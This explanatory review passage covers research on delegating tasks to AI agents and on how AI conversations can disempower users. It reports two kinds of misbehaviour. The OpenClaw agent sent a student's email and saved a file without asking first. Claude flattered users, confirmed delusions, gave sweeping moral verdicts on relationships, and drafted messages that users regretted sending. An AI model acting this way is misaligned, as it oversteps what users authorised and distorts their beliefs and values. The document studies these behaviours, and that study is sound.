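In the experiments on advice and cheating, researchers chose the tasks and decided what the AI could do, whereas in ordinary life people make those choices themselves. People may say they want one thing from an AI system, say another after using one, and do something different from both.

### What people say they would delegate

Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 people who had used AI before about everyday tasks that an AI agent might take on. Each person rated one task from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health, by saying how much of it they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They chose "the entire amount" in 15% of the 2,601 ratings and "none" in 16%. They most wanted to hand over travel and communication, and least wanted to hand over mental health and emotional support, where 32% of ratings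 were "none".

Respondents also rated, on a five-point scale, how much they trusted different ways of getting the same task done. An AI agent averaged 3.02, a human worker 3.41 and a human–AI team 3.43, so people trusted a team about as much as a person alone. This could be broad trust, if they expected the human to catch the AI's mistakes, but respondents weren't asked why. Their answers about how much the AI should lead such a team averaged 2.65, between "a little" and "a moderate amount".

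People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more. Each extra point of trust went with wanting about 0.47 points more automation on a scale from 0 to 4, after adjusting for the area of life and other factors. Wheeler and colleagues don't report how many people trusted an agent but still wanted to keep the task, though some of their figures suggest such people exist. Trust in AI was highest for learning (3.33), yet respondents thought learning tasks needed slightly more collaboration than average. This makes sense because people won't learn a language if an AI does all their exercises.

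Worry about losing a fulfilling activity also slightly reduced the desire to automate it, even at the same level of trust. Moving from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" lowered desired automation by about 0.31 points, the same effect as losing two thirds of a point of trust.

Once the analysis controlled for trust and the other factors, it found no detectable difference based on how much a task affected the well-being of people the respondent cared about. This is surprising if people treat moral decisions as special, but few of the 45 tasks, which included packing lists and unused subscriptions, involved much of a moral choice. Worry about areas such as emotional support may also have already shown up as low trust.

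Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", with the important decisions left to a human. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. The written answers support this less strongly than the conclusion suggests. In 48% of the 2,156 answers that the researchers could classify, respondents asked the AI to carry out the task, and in 66% they asked it to help or work alongside them, with some asking for both. In only 8.8% did they explicitly keep a right to review, approve or override.

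The true demand for approval may well be higher, because people imagining an agent may not think about the moment when it acts. Stated preferences generally have this weakness. These respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI (62% had a positive attitude to it), and none of them faced the consequences of the agent's mistakes.

### What future operators expect of an underwater vehicle

Schmitz and Braun (2025), in *Trust your MUM*, interviewed 21 people who might one day work with the Large Modifiable Underwater Mothership, an autonomous vehicle still in development. The interviewees included marine researchers and people who work in offshore energy and ship safety. The interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, and nobody had operated the vehicle, so the interviewees were describing what they expected of it.

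Many interviewees valued the vehicle because it could explore under Arctic ice, where communication is poor or impossible, yet they wanted to be able to intervene at any time, which requires reliable communication. One pointed out that people who insist on constant control may as well keep using vehicles attached to a cable.

Another interviewee wanted an emergency stop no matter how autonomous the vehicle was. He also described sending it beyond communication range, where he could no longer intervene, and added, "But that's my decision." Schmitz and Braun treat this as perceived control and conclude that people are more willing to give up actual control if they keep a sense of personal agency.

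The word "perceived" may understate this man's control. He can't stop the vehicle once it is out of range, but he does decide whether it goes. If he understands what it might do out of range and accepts that he may have to answer for it, he could meet the tracing condition for meaningful human control. The feeling of control is more worrying when it comes from something that gives no control, such as a reassuring display.

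Conversely, some interviewees saw a system's warnings as an intervention in their decisions, even though they would remain free to ignore them. A warning draws attention to some options and away from others, so one meant to support operators may make them feel less in charge.

Several of the interviewees' reasons for keeping human control were moral. They asked how an autonomous vessel would fulfil the duty to rescue people at sea. One said that good seamanship has no fixed numerical definition and partly means asking how you would feel in the other crew's position. Another wanted the operator to be able to override everything, even if doing so destroyed the system, just as he can keep a ship's engine running after it has lost oil pressure, and ruin it, to avoid a collision. A third doubted that anyone would accept responsibility for a machine without complete control over it, which is roughly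 the complaint behind the moral crumple zone.

The study interviewed only a few people, chosen to cover different jobs, so it can show what considerations people have in mind but not how common those considerations are. It also can't show whether those who insisted on constant control would still want it after a year of uneventful missions.

### What students said after an agent acted for them

In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 students each gave the same five tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and rated it on scales from 1 to 5 after each task.

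| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

For the email, the students' trust was about 0.8 points lower than the average for the other tasks, and their wish for the agent to ask first was about 2.1 points higher. The items measure different things, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable, but the students' demand for control seems to have changed more than their trust did. They didn't report that the email needed significantly more supervision than other tasks, so they seem to have wanted the agent to check with them once before sending it, rather than to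 watch it throughout.

High stakes alone can't explain this. Submitting the wrong file could hurt a student's grade, yet that task got scores similar to those of the harmless ones. But the agent only said which file to submit, so the student could check before doing anything, whereas the email went to someone else and could not be unsent. The results don't show whether it mattered more that the act was irreversible or that another person would see it.

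*Assistant or Actor?* calls the students' reaction *delegation regret*, meaning regret that an agent did something the user would not have authorised, even if the agent did it well. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking. Eight were also surprised that it had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them.

The idea is useful, but "not authorised" is debatable here. The task was to have the agent draft *and send* an email. One student acknowledged telling it to send the email, but still thought a person should review it first in case details needed adding or removing. People may not know what they are authorising until they read a draft. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so its quality may have caused some of the discomfort.

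The study has other limits. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and the email went to a test account. This version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing them first, so the students were reacting partly to one product's design. They also had only one short session to get used to the agent.

### How users of a coding agent change with practice

Records of use suggest that people want fewer checkpoints as they gain experience. Anthropic studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, although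 The Decoder describes that increase as small.

In Baum and Laux's terms, these users moved from being a gate towards being a switch, since the agent no longer waited for them at each step but they could still interrupt it. This changed the kind of control they had without necessarily reducing it. But the records don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. The people who kept using the agent may also be those who liked it from the start, in which case practice changed them less than it seems. And programmers can usually undo a bad edit, so their habits are a poor guide to how people would supervise an agent that sends emails, which are harder to take back.

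### Measuring disempowerment in conversations

Coding records show who approved a step, but not whether the result reflected the user's values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence on this question in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Someone deciding whether to support a building project in a forest could go wrong in any of these ways. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above a landscape she cares about. Or she might get both right, run out of time, and submit an AI-drafted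 comment that misstates her position.

A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these results. The rates of severe cases come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| Type of potential | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
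| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions, in different areas of life, to the AI | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

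Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model, removed conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe and wrote descriptions of what had happened. Software then grouped similar descriptions so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations.

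On a test set, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" as close enough to "severe". Small errors also matter because severe ratings are rare. Opus rated only about 48 in every 100,000 conversations as severe for value judgements. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 5,000 conversations, 20 of those 48 would be mistakes. The first filter also lost a little over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. It seems safe to conclude that severe cases are a small share of conversations, and that a service with many millions of users will still have a lot of them.

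### Moral verdicts and requests for permission

In the conversations with potential for value judgement distortion, Claude often acted as what Sharma and colleagues call a moral arbiter. In one group of conversations, users discussed their romantic relationships over dozens or hundreds of messages and asked questions like "am I wrong" and "what should I do". Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. In another group, Claude divided the blame for a dispute into percentages and cheered on plans to confront neighbours, relatives or business rivals. Users rarely objected.

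This looks like moral deference outside the laboratory, since users accepted verdicts without visibly weighing the reasons. But transcripts don't record what users thought before they asked. Someone who has already decided to leave her partner may ask Claude for reassurance and then appear to follow its advice.

Some users also asked Claude for permission. They called it "Master" or "guru" and wrote "can I" or "may I" before decisions about their daily routines, relationships and money. Sharma and colleagues call this *authority projection*. They don't count it as disempowerment in itself, since people also reasonably treat doctors as authorities. But signs of actual harm were more common in conversations where it occurred.

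Anthropic's estimate that severe authority projection occurs in about 1 in 3,900 conversations is probably too high. When the researchers examined conversations their classifier had flagged as moderate or severe, the second most common pattern was users making Claude call them master, the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. Some of the other flagged conversations involved role-play.

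The ratings also rest on a philosophical assumption. A conversation gets the best rating for value judgements if the AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives, which is close to what the Socratic assistant does. Someone who agrees with Enoch that people should sometimes defer to a better judge could reply that a user occasionally needs a clear verdict. For example, "you must leave" may be good advice if a partner really is violent.

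*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares advice from language models with advice from an online community. It finds that the models hedge most on the subjects where the community most favoured leaving a partner, such as abuse and controlling behaviour, and suggests that researchers should consider the harm of withholding such advice as well as the harm of giving it. This finding is compatible with the previous one, because models could hedge in most conversations and still give confident verdicts in a small share of them. Both the community and the models have only one partner's account, so agreement between them doesn't show that the advice is right.

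### Which parts of autonomy the records cover

Sharma and colleagues cite Prunkl's division of autonomy into authenticity (values that are one's own) and agency (real options and the power to act on them). Value judgement distortion is a problem with authenticity. Reality distortion is harder to classify. If Claude's flattery leads a user to believe that her colleagues are spying on her, her authenticity suffers because the belief results from a distorting influence. But Sharma and colleagues would still call her disempowered if she had reached the false belief entirely by herself.

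The problem with action distortion is that what a user does may not express what she values. It mostly isn't a loss of agency in Prunkl's sense, because a user who sends a message that Claude wrote had plenty of other options, including writing her own.

The study deliberately leaves out what options a person has. By its definition, a prisoner can be fully empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. The records therefore provide little evidence about agency as Prunkl defines it. They may also miss a patient who loses the last intensive-care bed because of a computed ranking, or an applicant whose loan is refused by a bank's software, since these people might never have a conversation with an AI.

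### Regret after approving a message

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that this potential had been realized, such as users reporting that they had acted on a false belief or regretted following advice. They found signs of reality distortion in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of action distortion in about 1 in 5,600. In one group of roughly 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many came back upset, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

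The students wanted to see an email before it went out. These users could, because they sent the messages themselves, but some still felt afterwards that the words were not theirs. A final check lets a person decide whether to send a message, but it helps keep the message authentic only if she compares the draft with what she wants to say. Someone who asked for a script because she didn't know what to say has little to compare it with.

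The researchers found no signs of actual value judgement distortion in the week's sample, but this is weak evidence that it didn't happen. They could detect it only if a user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation, and a person whose values have shifted may see nothing to regret. They also analysed each conversation separately, so they would not have linked a complaint made in a new conversation the next day to the original one.

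In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval was below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, but it stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them. People who choose to rate a conversation aren't typical users, but the pattern suggests that users' approval in the moment is a poor guide to what they would endorse on reflection.

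The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers recommend interviewing users and following them across several conversations. For value judgements, interviewers could use the test that Prunkl draws from Christman's work and ask users whether, after reflection, they endorse their decisions.
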